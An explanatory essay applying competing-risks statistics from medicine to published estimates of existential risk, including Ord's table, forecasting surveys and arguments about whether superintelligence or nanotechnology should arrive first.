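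The cumulative incidence of cardiovascular death was 36.8%, which is 5,970 divided by 16,237. The Kaplan-Meier figure was 43.0%, or 6.2 percentage points higher. Kaplan-Meier survival chances for separate causes multiply to give the overall chance of survival (in the cohort of 100, 50% times 40% is 20%). In Ontario 37.1% of patients survived, so the Kaplan-Meier figure for death from other causes must have been about 35%. The figures for the two causes therefore add up to about 78%, although only 62.9% of patients died.

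An error of this kind can change treatment. Austin and colleagues cite a study by Wolbers and others of coronary heart disease in older women, in which a standard model put 18% of the women in the high-risk group. A model that allowed for death from other causes put only 8% in that group. As a rule of thumb, Austin and colleagues suggest that researchers take the problem seriously once competing events affect more than 10% of patients.

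In the Ontario data, patients who had cancer when they entered hospital were also less likely to die of heart disease, with an incidence ratio of about 0.82 on the researchers' scale. But among patients who were still alive at any given time, those with cancer died of heart disease at almost the same rate as the others (a ratio of 0.96, which was not statistically distinguishable from one). The difference in incidence arose because cancer raised the rate of death from other causes by 85%, so fewer patients with cancer lived long enough to die of heart disease.

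### What death records cannot settle

The records for the cohort of 100 are not enough to determine the net risk of cancer, because they do not show what would have happened to the 50 heart patients if their hearts had been healthy. If 60% of them would have died of cancer by the end of the second year, the same share as among the survivors, the net risk is 60%. If all 50 would have died of cancer, perhaps because they were frail, it is 80%. If none would have, it is 30%.

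If risks interact only through preemption, a net risk lies between the crude risk from the same cause and the total risk. The statistician Peterson worked out bounds of this kind in 1976, and *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model* (2022) notes that they are wide when nothing else limits how the risks depend on each other. For the Ontario patients, the net risk of cardiovascular death could be anything from 36.8% to 62.9%. The Kaplan-Meier figure of 43.0% is one value in that range, and only the assumption that the risks are independent justifies choosing it.

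It would be natural to test that assumption against the data. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this is impossible when the data consist only of the time and cause of each death. Let $Q_j(t)$ be the probability of living past time $t$ and then dying of cause $j$. Whatever these probabilities are, there is a model with independent causes that reproduces all of them exactly. To build it, give each cause the hazard rate

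$$r_j(t)=\frac{-Q_j'(t)}{Q_1(t)+\dots+Q_k(t)}.$$

The numerator is the rate at which people die of cause $j$ at time $t$, and the denominator is the share of people still alive. Since this method always produces a perfect fit, the fit is no evidence that the causes are independent. Tsiatis remarked that researchers who assumed independence often ended their studies with "expressions of satisfaction" at how well their calculations matched the data.

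He also showed how far off such calculations can be. In his example, the chance that someone would survive one cause past time $t_1$ and another past time $t_2$ is $e^{-\lambda t_1-\mu t_2-\delta t_1t_2}$. The last term makes the causes dependent, so that people who would survive one for a long time tend to die early from the other. With $\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.2$ and $\delta=0.02$, the true net risk from the first cause over five units of time is $1-e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. Even with unlimited data, a researcher who assumed independence would get $1-e^{-0.75}$, or 53%. The estimate is too high because the people still alive at any moment have survived the second cause, which makes them unusually vulnerable to the first.

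Cox noticed the problem in 1959, and Crowder later called it an "identifiability crisis". According to *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013), even someone who knew both net risks exactly could not work out from the records how the two causes depend on each other.

In *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), Heckman and Honoré found conditions under which data on the characteristics of the people in a study overcome the problem. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) uses two characteristics, each of which affects the timing of one cause of death but not the other. If the dependence also belongs to a certain mathematical family, the data determine how strong it is. The data can also contradict these assumptions but cannot directly confirm them, because nobody observes when the preempted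 death would have occurred. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) holds that any assumption that yields more informative results is untestable. That seems too strong if data can refute some of these assumptions, but an assumption that passes such a test may still be false.

Some statisticians object to the idea of a date on which someone would have died of a cause that did not kill them. *Understanding competing risks* lists the main objections: the problem that Tsiatis proved, the fact that these dates are hypothetical, and doubt about whether they help answer researchers' original questions.

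### One patient, still alive

The same arithmetic applies to existential risk. An estimate of the risk from AI that assumes no other catastrophe corresponds to a Kaplan-Meier figure. As with the apparent benefit of cancer, the unconditional risk from AI would fall if engineered pandemics became more dangerous, even if AI were no safer. Someone who followed only that figure could mistake the fall for progress in AI safety. The 10% rule of thumb is also a reasonable guide here, since preemption matters little when the other risks are small.

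Austin and colleagues could count 5,970 cardiovascular deaths, but there is only one humanity and it has not died out, so nobody can estimate even the unconditional risks by counting. Tsiatis's result means that a record of other civilisations would not be enough to determine the net risks either. Suppose someone had watched thousands of civilisations like ours and found that biological catastrophes ended 90% of them and AI ended 9%, as in Turchin's example. The net risk from AI could still be anything from 9% to 99%. The 90% for independent dangers and the 97.5% for the world of careful and careless governments are both consistent with that record.

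Bernoulli applied a seventeenth-century table to children born in 1760 by assuming that death rates stayed the same. That assumption is implausible for existential risk, because several of the main dangers come from technologies that did not exist a century ago.

Tsiatis concluded that a realistic treatment of competing risks depends on studying the biology more closely. As an example, he quoted another statistician, Chiang, who asked whether people with heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia than people without it. Forecasters of existential risk can similarly ask whether a world that mishandles dangerous pathogens is also more likely to mishandle AI. They also need to specify how the biological danger would be removed. A vaccine against every engineered virus would leave governments as careless as before, but under a treaty that ended dangerous research, governments might develop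 habits that also made AI safer. The net risk from AI could therefore differ between the two cases.

Medicine has another advantage because doctors sometimes remove a cause of death. Smallpox is gone, so in principle researchers can compare Bernoulli's prediction with what followed. Yet Dietz and Heesterbeek report that researchers still debate how much the decline of smallpox in the nineteenth century contributed to population growth. Such a comparison would be harder still for humanity as a whole, because there is no separate population to compare it with.

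Forecasters can still split a risk into steps, as Bernoulli did. He separated the chance of catching smallpox from the chance of dying of it, and they can separate the chance of a great war or pandemic from the chance that it ends humanity. This helps only if there is information about each step. In 1772 the mathematician Johann Lambert tried to improve on Bernoulli's work using the ages of 1,455 people who had died of smallpox in The Hague. He could not tell from deaths alone whether the disease was common or deadly at a given age, so he had to assume that the chances of catching it and of dying of it varied with age in the same way. Jean Trembley, who also attempted the problem, later apologised to his readers for a method "worth absolutely nothing". Forecasters of existential risk can estimate the first step from many past wars and pandemics, but none of these ended humanity. Turchin and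 Denkenberger's suggested figure of at least 1% for the step from global catastrophe to extinction is therefore a judgement that cannot be checked against death records.

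## What published estimates of existential risk add up to

When the same people estimate both the separate existential risks and the total, anyone can compare the sum of the separate estimates with the total, even though nobody can check either against a record of past extinctions. In the lists that give both, the separate risks add up to 19% at most, far below the sums of more than 100% in the earlier examples. With sums this small, preemption accounts for a difference of about one percentage point between the sum and the total, and rounding, the use of medians and overlapping categories can have larger effects.

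### Ord's table

The most complete list of estimates is in *The Precipice* (2020), where Toby Ord puts a probability on each of eleven dangers causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | In per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
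| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Sum of the rows | 1 in 5.3 | 19.0% |
| Ord's own total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

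One row is for dangers that nobody has foreseen, so the list should be complete. If the rows were unconditional risks in the strict sense, they would add up to exactly Ord's total of 16.7%, but they add up to 2.3 points more. If each row were instead a conditional risk, given survival of the dangers before it, the total would be 17.8% in any order, which is still higher than Ord's. Independent net risks would give the same 17.8%.

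Ord may have rounded his total. Combining the risks gives 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6, while adding them gives a total that rounds to 1 in 5. This is only weak evidence that he combined them, because the rows are round numbers too. The total may also reflect the positive correlation that Ord expects between most risks, which would lower it if the rows are net risks.

The gap is too small to settle the matter, given how uncertain the estimates are. Ord warns in the table's caption that each one "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", so the risk from AI alone could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), the researcher Michael Aird finds even that range surprisingly narrow. There is some support for his view in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential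 Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), which describes two sets of researchers who applied the same simple model to the risk of a pandemic from influenza research and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. If every estimate in Ord's table were three times as high, the sum would be 57% and the total for independent risks 47%, so the gap due to preemption would be ten percentage points instead of one.

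Ord's account of the AI row suggests that he had an unconditional risk in mind. Aird (2020), a database of published estimates, quotes an interview in which Ord splits the 10% into two steps. He gives a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. He calls the product the chance that "that's the time where we lost control of the future", which sounds like the catastrophe that actually happens. But Ord bases the 50% partly on surveys of AI experts and the public. If the respondents assumed that research would continue undisturbed, the 50% ignores futures in which a war or a pandemic stops the work, and the 10% is closer to a net risk. The difference would be small, because even if all the other dangers in the table came before AI, they would reduce its 10% only to 9.1%.

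Ord's figures also allow for the efforts he expects people to make as the dangers grow. *xrisk questions*, which reproduces entries from a later version of Aird's database, points out that Ord's "business as usual" estimate is on the sheet for conditional estimates. That estimate is conditional on how hard people try to reduce the risks, not on which catastrophe comes first.

Ord later explained that, for dangers such as nuclear war and supervolcanoes, he assumed a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, but that humanity would recover from nine collapses in ten. Direct extinction and unrecovered collapse therefore contribute about equally to his estimate for each of these dangers. He left out the ways in which one danger makes others worse. For climate change, this indirect effect could be larger than the estimate itself. Ord gives climate change 0.1%,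 but he guessed in the interview that total risk would fall by 0.1 to 1 percentage points (on Aird's reading) if climate change were no longer an issue, because international tensions would ease and the people now working on it could turn to other dangers.

### Surveys in which the parts fall short

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports how likely participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford thought various disasters were to cause human extinction before 2100. The median estimates were 5% for nanotechnology weapons, 5% for superintelligent AI, 4% for all wars, 2% for the biggest engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear wars, 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident, 0.05% for the biggest natural pandemic and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism. These add up to 17.6%, or 16.6% without nuclear wars, which the figure for all wars already includes. The median answer to a separate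 question about the overall risk of extinction was 19%.

The estimates for the separate risks therefore add up to less than the estimate for total risk. An incomplete list of risks could produce this gap, but preemption could not. Sandberg and Bostrom did not intend their list to cover every big risk, and participants suggested several additions, including a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroids and physics experiments.

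Medians are another possible reason, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median total, even if every participant is consistent. Suppose three people each see a 30% chance of extinction, and each attributes all of it to a different cause. For any one cause, two of the three answer zero, so all three medians are zero, although the median total is 30%. The sum can also be too high: if each person gives 10% to two of the three causes and each leaves out a different one, the medians add up to 30%, although everyone's total is 20%. Average risks, by contrast, add up to the average total if everyone answers every question with unconditional risks and the list of causes is complete.

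In the Oxford survey, the median chances of disasters that kill at least a million people, including 98% for wars and 60% for a natural pandemic, add up to 273%. All these disasters could happen in the same century, so their chances can add up to more than 100% without preemption or conditional probability.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used more demanding methods. From June to October, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts), debated in teams and revised their estimates. Hadshar and the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, report the results. For extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000, the superforecasters' medians were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons, 0.01% for engineered pathogens, 0.0018% for natural pathogens, and 0.0043% for causes unrelated to humans, such as asteroids.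 These add up to 0.47%. When the organisers asked separately about extinction from any cause, the median was 1%.

More than half of the superforecasters' total therefore has no named cause. In Ord's table, the two rows for other and unforeseen human-made risks make up 28% of the sum. The superforecasters may also have had unnamed dangers in mind, but the gap could also come from using medians. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey, held after the tournament because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information. For disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' estimates for separate causes came closer to adding up to their total.

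| Estimates | Outcome | Sum of parts | Parts combined as independent | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 19.0% | 17.8% | 16.7% |
| Oxford survey, without the nuclear war row | Extinction by 2100 | 16.6% | 15.6% | 19% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.47% | 0.47% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 9.05% |

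The same test does not work for the tournament's expert forecasts. The 3% that Hadshar gives for extinction from AI is the median of 29 AI specialists, while the 6% for extinction from any cause in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* is the median for experts in all the tournament's fields. The two groups overlap, but their medians do not describe a single set of beliefs, so subtracting one from the other does not give the experts' estimate for everything except AI.

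*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June of that year, provides a newer comparison. It again concerns disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, most of which would not be existential. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of such a disaster from AI by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The institute also divided each expert's AI figure by that expert's total before taking the median, which avoids the problem with medians. The median share for AI was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

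For someone who holds both median estimates, 5% is the chance that another cause produces a disaster *and AI does not*. The total chance of a disaster from other causes could be anything from 5% to 15%, because a nuclear war and an AI disaster could each kill a tenth of humanity in the same century. The 10% for AI is also conditional, and falls to 2% if progress is slow. Calculating an unconditional figure would require weighting each scenario by its probability.

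### Which estimates are conditional?

Aird's database has separate sheets for different kinds of estimate. The main sheet is mostly for unconditional estimates, such as the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe. A second is for conditional estimates, such as the chance of an existential catastrophe if a nuclear war occurs, and a third is for less extreme events, such as the war itself. Ord's estimates for nuclear war appear on all three. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a hundred years at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%. Multiplying these gives the 0.1% in his table.

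An estimate on the main sheet could still assume that nothing else destroys humanity first, so this sorting does not show which estimates are conditional in the sense that matters for preemption. Aird warns, including in the May 2023 version, that it is often hard to tell what an estimate refers to and what conditions it assumes. For example, in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the average chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level machine intelligence was 18%, assuming that such machines will at some point exist. This estimate is on the conditional sheet. A similar survey from 2017 gave 5% and is on the main sheet, although a question about the long-run impact of these machines seems to presuppose that somebody builds them.

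Conditions can change one person's estimate a great deal. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave about a 5% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by working against humans. He gave about 10% if people concerned with the long-term future made no extra effort to prevent it, and about 70% if AI improved in a sudden jump. The figures still constrain one another. If a jump leads to catastrophe 70% of the time, and the risk over all futures is only 5%, the chance of a jump can be at most about 7%. (Aird cautions that Shah may not have meant the numbers very literally, and thinks he later raised the 5% to about 9% because he had become more pessimistic about sudden jumps.)

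In a follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who responded put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human labour across the board, arrives by 2070. Their earlier unconditional figure for extinction from AI was 0.225%. The conditional risk from AI alone is as large as the 1% that all the superforecasters gave for extinction from any cause. These two figures are consistent because the first is a share of the futures with AGI by 2070 and the second is a share of all futures.

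The estimates also cover different periods. The philosopher John Leslie gave a risk of at least 30% over five centuries, while the Oxford total covers 92 years. Aird's database converts both to a risk per century, 6.9% for Leslie and 20.5% for Oxford. The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, which Leslie may not have believed.

### What a high estimate leaves for everything else

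Someone who gives AI 10%, as Ord does, has 90 points left and will hardly run out. But some people give much higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked people attending a summit on existential risk, in February 2026, for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 published answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine people answered 70% or more. (The sample probably leans towards high estimates, as the report on the survey acknowledges, because it consists of people who chose to work on these risks.)

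The survey had no question about how the total divides among causes, but in any division the unconditional probabilities of the causes and of survival must add up to 100%. Someone who gives AI an unconditional 60% and accepts Ord's figures for everything else, which add up to 9%, must put the chance of survival at 31%.

Suppose they also put the risk from engineered pandemics at 50%. The two figures cannot both be unconditional, but the figure for the later danger could be conditional on surviving the earlier one. The total risk is then 80%, whichever danger comes first.

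It therefore matters whether a high estimate is conditional or unconditional. The main sheet of Aird's database includes a 50% estimate from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. If that estimate is unconditional, it leaves at most 50 percentage points for everything else. The sheet also includes estimates of between a third and a half from the researcher Stuart Armstrong for the chance of humanity "not surviving AI". These seem to assume that AI has arrived. If so, one has to multiply them by the chance that AI arrives before working out what is left for other causes. With Ord's 50% chance of arrival this century, Armstrong's estimates become 17% to 25%.

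Two people could also give the same total but mean different things by it, because they count different outcomes as catastrophes. In the discussion of the 2026 survey, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt in which a takeover leads to human extinction within 300 years about a quarter of the time. In a list of existential catastrophes that counts any permanent takeover, AI would account for about 35 percentage points. In a list of extinctions, it would account for only about 9, and a pandemic that killed everyone after a takeover could have its own entry. Some of the survey's respondents said that permanent disempowerment might not be a catastrophe if the future still reflected human values.

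### One catastrophe under two headings

Suppose someone estimates the existential risk from AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at 3%, and both figures include a 1% chance that a pathogen designed by AI ends humanity. The sum is 13%, but the total risk is 12%, because the sum counts that catastrophe twice. This double counting is separate from preemption, and it can make even unconditional risks add up to more than the total risk.

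Overlap is hard to avoid because disasters rarely have a single cause. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. They point out that most studies treat dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as distinct, although a global catastrophe usually combines a triggering event, a breakdown that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to contain it. The Oxford survey's row for all wars may overlap with other rows besides the one for nuclear wars, since armies could also use nanotechnology weapons or engineered pathogens.

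Aird lists five things that "unaligned AI" might cover in Ord's table, from AI systems that seek power to systems that faithfully serve a malicious ruler or destabilise nuclear deterrence as a side effect. He could not tell which of them Ord included in the 10% estimate. Ord's row for other human-made risks covers dystopian scenarios, so a permanent dictatorship that relied on obedient AI could belong there, under AI, or under both. If Ord left such cases out of both rows, the sum would be too low.

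The experts in the 2026 survey also disagreed about how much of the danger to attribute to AI. Those who gave it a high share argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it was hard to imagine. Others saw the main dangers apart from AI as substantial in their own right. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the chance of every scenario and still give AI very different shares, if one counted a nuclear war that AI helped to start as an AI catastrophe and the other counted it as a nuclear one.

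Figures with a shared condition can reveal the problem. The forecasting site Metaculus has asked, in separate questions, which cause would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. One set of answers had AI at 34%, nuclear war at 30%, natural pandemics at 11%, climate change or attempts to engineer the climate at 6%, nanotechnology at 3% and other causes at 21%. These already add up to 105%, without bioengineered pathogens. Preemption can't explain the excess, because every figure is a share of the same futures. Either the categories overlap or the answers to the separate questions are inconsistent. (Sandberg and Bostrom mention a psychological reason why separate estimates may come out too high, the "unpacking bias".)

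### Two attempts at a clean partition

A scenario model posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2023 avoids double counting by dividing the futures in which AGI arrives by 2070 into non-overlapping scenarios. In the model, the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe in those futures is 26%. The catastrophes are split into sixteen branches according to whether competition to build AI is intense, whether AI improves quickly, whether one system dominates, and whether the AI has the goals its makers intended. In one branch, competition is intense (60%), progress is fast (50% given intense competition), one system dominates (60% given both) and its goals are wrong (70% given all three). Multiplying these figures gives the branch's share of the catastrophes, 12.6%. The shares of all sixteen branches add up to 100%.

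Within each branch, the model separates cases in which people lose control of an AI from all other cases, and permanent catastrophes from recoverable ones. Overall, 5.7% of the futures with AGI contain a permanent loss of control, and 6.0% contain some other permanent catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or pandemic that AI made worse. Recoverable losses of control make up 3.3%, and other recoverable catastrophes make up 10.9%. A case that combines a loss of control with another kind of catastrophe, such as a misaligned AI that damages public debate and so causes a nuclear war, counts as a loss of control.

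These categories do not overlap, but the numbers may still be wrong. The 26% comes from two Metaculus forecasts. One gives a 38% chance that the world's population falls by at least a tenth within five years at some point before 2100, and the other gives a 46% chance that an AI failure would be responsible for such a catastrophe. The model multiplies these to get 17%, then divides by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070. This assumes that all the AI catastrophes happen in futures with AGI by 2070. The model also attributes about two thirds of the 26% to catastrophes other than loss of control, many of which people might not describe as an AI failure. The permanent catastrophes add up to 11.7%, but only of the futures with AGI. Multiplying that by 65% gives 7.6%, which can be compared with Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war.

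Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the futures differently. They describe four routes to an AI catastrophe (misaligned AI, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure) and accept that these overlap. They also distinguish three existential outcomes that can overlap, namely extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. To count each future only once, they ignore the routes and ask whether a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe, $C$, took place. If $E$ means that at least one of the three outcomes occurs, then

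$$P(E)=P(C)\,(1-Q)+P(E \text{ without } C),$$

where $Q$ is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes given the catastrophe. The last term allows for futures in which people gradually hand over power to AI and never get it back, without any sudden disaster. The formula does not require the routes or outcomes to be independent.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe, $P(C)$, is 20%, and the chance of escaping permanent harm when one occurs, $Q$, is 70%. The first term is then 20% × 30%, or 6%. If another 4% of futures reach a permanent loss without such a catastrophe, the total is 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that $Q$ can be misleading on its own. Suppose better safeguards prevent many of the milder catastrophes, so that $P(C)$ falls to 8% and $Q$ to 50%. Each remaining catastrophe is more likely to cause permanent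 harm, but the first term has fallen from 6% to 4%.

Neither partition has a separate branch for futures in which something else destroys humanity before advanced AI exists. The LessWrong model excludes them by assuming that AGI arrives. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, an asteroid that killed everyone before then would belong to the last term, along with the gradual loss of power to AI, unless $E$ includes only outcomes that AI causes.

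## Superintelligence and the order in which dangerous technologies arrive

Superintelligence could preempt other catastrophes by ending humanity first. It could also preempt them if it went well and people used it to prevent pandemics, wars and accidents with other technologies. In that case, the order in which technologies arrive affects the total risk as well as how that risk is divided among the dangers.

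### Nanotechnology before or after superintelligence

The best-known argument about order concerns molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical ability to build machines with atomic precision. In 2002, Bostrom roughly ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct and put the deliberate misuse of this technology first. Someone could release bacteria-sized robots that feed on dirt or living matter and copy themselves until they destroy the biosphere. Bostrom thought such robots would be considerably easier to design than a defence against them, so the weapon would probably exist for a period before the defence did. Governments would struggle to control the technology during that period because it doesn't need rare radioactive materials or large factories.

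Bostrom argued that it would be better to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology. Superintelligence could advise on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology research so much that the period of vulnerability would be shorter. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also held that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, so postponing them does not avoid them.

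Suppose, with made-up numbers, that superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending humanity when it arrives and nanotechnology has a 30% chance. If superintelligence comes first and, where it goes well, removes the risk from nanotechnology completely, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, it ends humanity in 30 of 100 futures, and superintelligence then does so in a fifth of the other 70, or 14, for a total of 44%. The 24-point difference comes entirely from the assumption that superintelligence removes the risk from nanotechnology. Without that assumption, the total would be 44% in either order.

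The argument does not require superintelligence to be the less dangerous of the two. With an AI risk of 60% and a nanotechnology risk of 5%, the total is 60% if AI comes first and 62% if nanotechnology does. But that advantage is fragile. If AI researchers used the extra time to bring the AI risk down from 60% to 55%, the total with nanotechnology first would be about 57%, and that order would be the better one. In general, let $n$ be the risk from nanotechnology, $a$ the risk from AI if it comes first, and $a'$ the risk from AI if it comes second. AI first is better when

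$$a < n+(1-n)\,a'.$$

If nanotechnology would do little about the risks of AI, as Bostrom claims, then $a'$ is about the same as $a$. The inequality holds for any nanotechnology risk above zero if the two are equal.

He allowed one possible exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy the workings of a human brain into a computer (uploading), and some people may think it important to reach superintelligence that way. With the original figures, this makes no difference, because even if uploading removed the AI risk entirely, nanotechnology would still have its own 30% risk, which is higher than the 20% AI risk. The exception matters only if nanotechnology is fairly safe. If its risk is 10%, and uploading cuts the AI risk from 20% to 5%, developing nanotechnology first gives a total risk of 14.5%.

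Nanotechnology could also make AI more dangerous. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), Bostrom counted better computing hardware among the existential risks of nanotechnology research, because it could bring advanced AI sooner. More computing power lets developers rely on brute force instead of understanding what they build. If this raised the AI risk from 20% to 30%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 51%. Bostrom was more worried about self-replicating machines and arms races, and he thought that faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk overall.

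### Differential technological development

The advice about nanotechnology is one case of a broader policy that Bostrom named *differential technological development*. It means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He proposed it because he doubted that bans would work. A feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, and a single breach of a ban on self-replicating robots could be fatal. Governments and funders can still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. In biology, for example, they can promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying work that would help someone make a weapon. Bostrom considered an advance neutral if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it.

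It is unclear what the policy implies for superintelligence, which is both a dangerous technology and a possible protection against others. In 2002 Bostrom used the policy to argue for developing superintelligence early. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the arguments in his later book, lists it as a reason to slow superintelligence down. Whether the policy favors developing superintelligence sooner or later depends on how large the AI risk is, how much that risk would fall with time, and how much other risk superintelligence would remove.

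### Would a safe superintelligence remove the other risks?

Bostrom returned to the order of arrival in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that superintelligence would virtually eliminate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, or at least make them survivable, for instance by helping humanity to settle in space. He acknowledged that these risks are comparatively small. In Ord's table they add up to about 0.02% over a century, so removing them would hardly change the total risk.

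Bostrom was more cautious about dangers that people create, saying that superintelligence would "eliminate or reduce many" of them. A total risk of 20% when AI comes first is therefore the best case. If superintelligence only halved the nanotechnology risk, from 30% to 15%, the total would be 32%.

Bostrom expects superintelligence to reduce the risk mainly by preventing accidents, since it would make fewer mistakes than people and be better at recognising when it needed to take precautions. But he had written in 2002 that accidents with nanotechnology were a smaller concern than malicious use. Greater competence would not prevent malicious use, because a superintelligence that did whatever its owner wanted could design weapons as well as defences.

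To rule out deliberate misuse, someone would have to use superintelligence to watch or overpower everyone who might attempt it, and that much power is also dangerous. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential catastrophes includes one in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and shapes the whole future according to its own values. Suppose this happens in a tenth of the futures in which superintelligence does what its makers want. The total with AI first then rises from 20% to 28%, even though nanotechnology never harms anyone.

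If several rival states had superintelligence, no single one could police the others. Bostrom worried that nanotechnology would give each side strong reasons to keep building weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. Better research would not remove those reasons. Superintelligence might help the rivals negotiate and verify an agreement, but only if they wanted one.

Faster research could also raise or lower the risk, because it would produce weapons sooner as well as defences. In its section "A century in a decade", Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists inventions and discoveries made between 1925 and 2025, including penicillin, biological weapons and the atomic bomb. If AI produced a similar set in ten years, the gap between each weapon and its defence might shrink, as Bostrom hoped. But if each new weapon carried a fixed risk however quickly the defence followed,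 speed would not reduce the total risk. Ten weapons with a risk of 1% each would give a total of 9.6% whether they arrived over a century or a decade, and over a decade governments would have less time to adapt to each one.

Superintelligence is one of several possible protections. In 2002 Bostrom also recommended information technology, surveillance and methods of making people more intelligent, because each could reduce a wide range of threats. If such measures, or AI systems well short of superintelligence, cut the nanotechnology risk from 30% to 5%, the total risk from developing nanotechnology first would be 24%. Developing superintelligence first would then be safer by only four percentage points, and a small improvement in AI safety during the wait for superintelligence could make nanotechnology first the safer order.

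Even the asymmetry between superintelligence and nanotechnology is open to doubt. A state with sole control of advanced nanotechnology might be able to shut down every reckless AI project and give researchers as much time as they needed. This would require the same sort of dominance as a superintelligence that polices the world, and would carry the same danger of a permanent dictatorship.

The premise is therefore most plausible for natural hazards and accidents, and least plausible for war and deliberate misuse, where superintelligence would have to change what people can do to each other or what they want to do.

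### Worlds with and without superintelligence

If superintelligence can remove other risks, an estimate of another risk "given no AI catastrophe" is hard to interpret. There might be no AI catastrophe because nobody builds superintelligence, or because somebody does and it goes well. The other risks may be serious in the first case and absent in the second.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence, and that it ends humanity in 60% of the futures where they do. Suppose also that nanotechnology ends humanity in 50% of the futures without superintelligence and in none of those where superintelligence goes well. Then out of 100 futures, superintelligence ends humanity in 48, nanotechnology ends it in 10, and humanity survives both in 42.

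| Scenario | Futures | AI catastrophe | Nanotechnology catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence goes badly | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Superintelligence goes well | 32 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| No superintelligence | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All futures | 100 | 48 | 10 | 42 |

An AI researcher could correctly say that superintelligence, if built, has a 60% chance of ending humanity. A nanotechnology researcher could correctly say that nanotechnology has a 50% chance of doing so in a world without superintelligence. These conditional risks add up to 110%, but the unconditional risks are 48% and 10%, which total 58%.

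Of the 52 futures without an AI catastrophe, nanotechnology ends ten, or 19%. This figure is the correct average of a 50% risk in 20 of those futures and zero risk in the other 32. If a government learned that nobody would ever build superintelligence, it would have to raise its estimate from 19% to 50%.

The net risk from nanotechnology has the same problem, because it depends on how the AI risk is removed. If a permanent ban prevented anyone from building superintelligence, all hundred futures would lack it, and nanotechnology would end 50 of them, a net risk of 50%. If researchers instead made superintelligence perfectly safe, it would go well in 80 futures, and nanotechnology would end ten of the remaining 20, a net risk of 10%.

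The example also breaks the 63% limit, since the two scenario figures add up to more than one and yet the total is only 58%. The limit holds for dangers in sequence, where risks of 60% and 50% would leave 40% times 50%, or 20%, of futures alive. Here no future faces both of them. A world either contains superintelligence or does not, so each figure applies only to its own share of the futures:

$$0.8\times 60\%+0.2\times 50\%=58\%.$$

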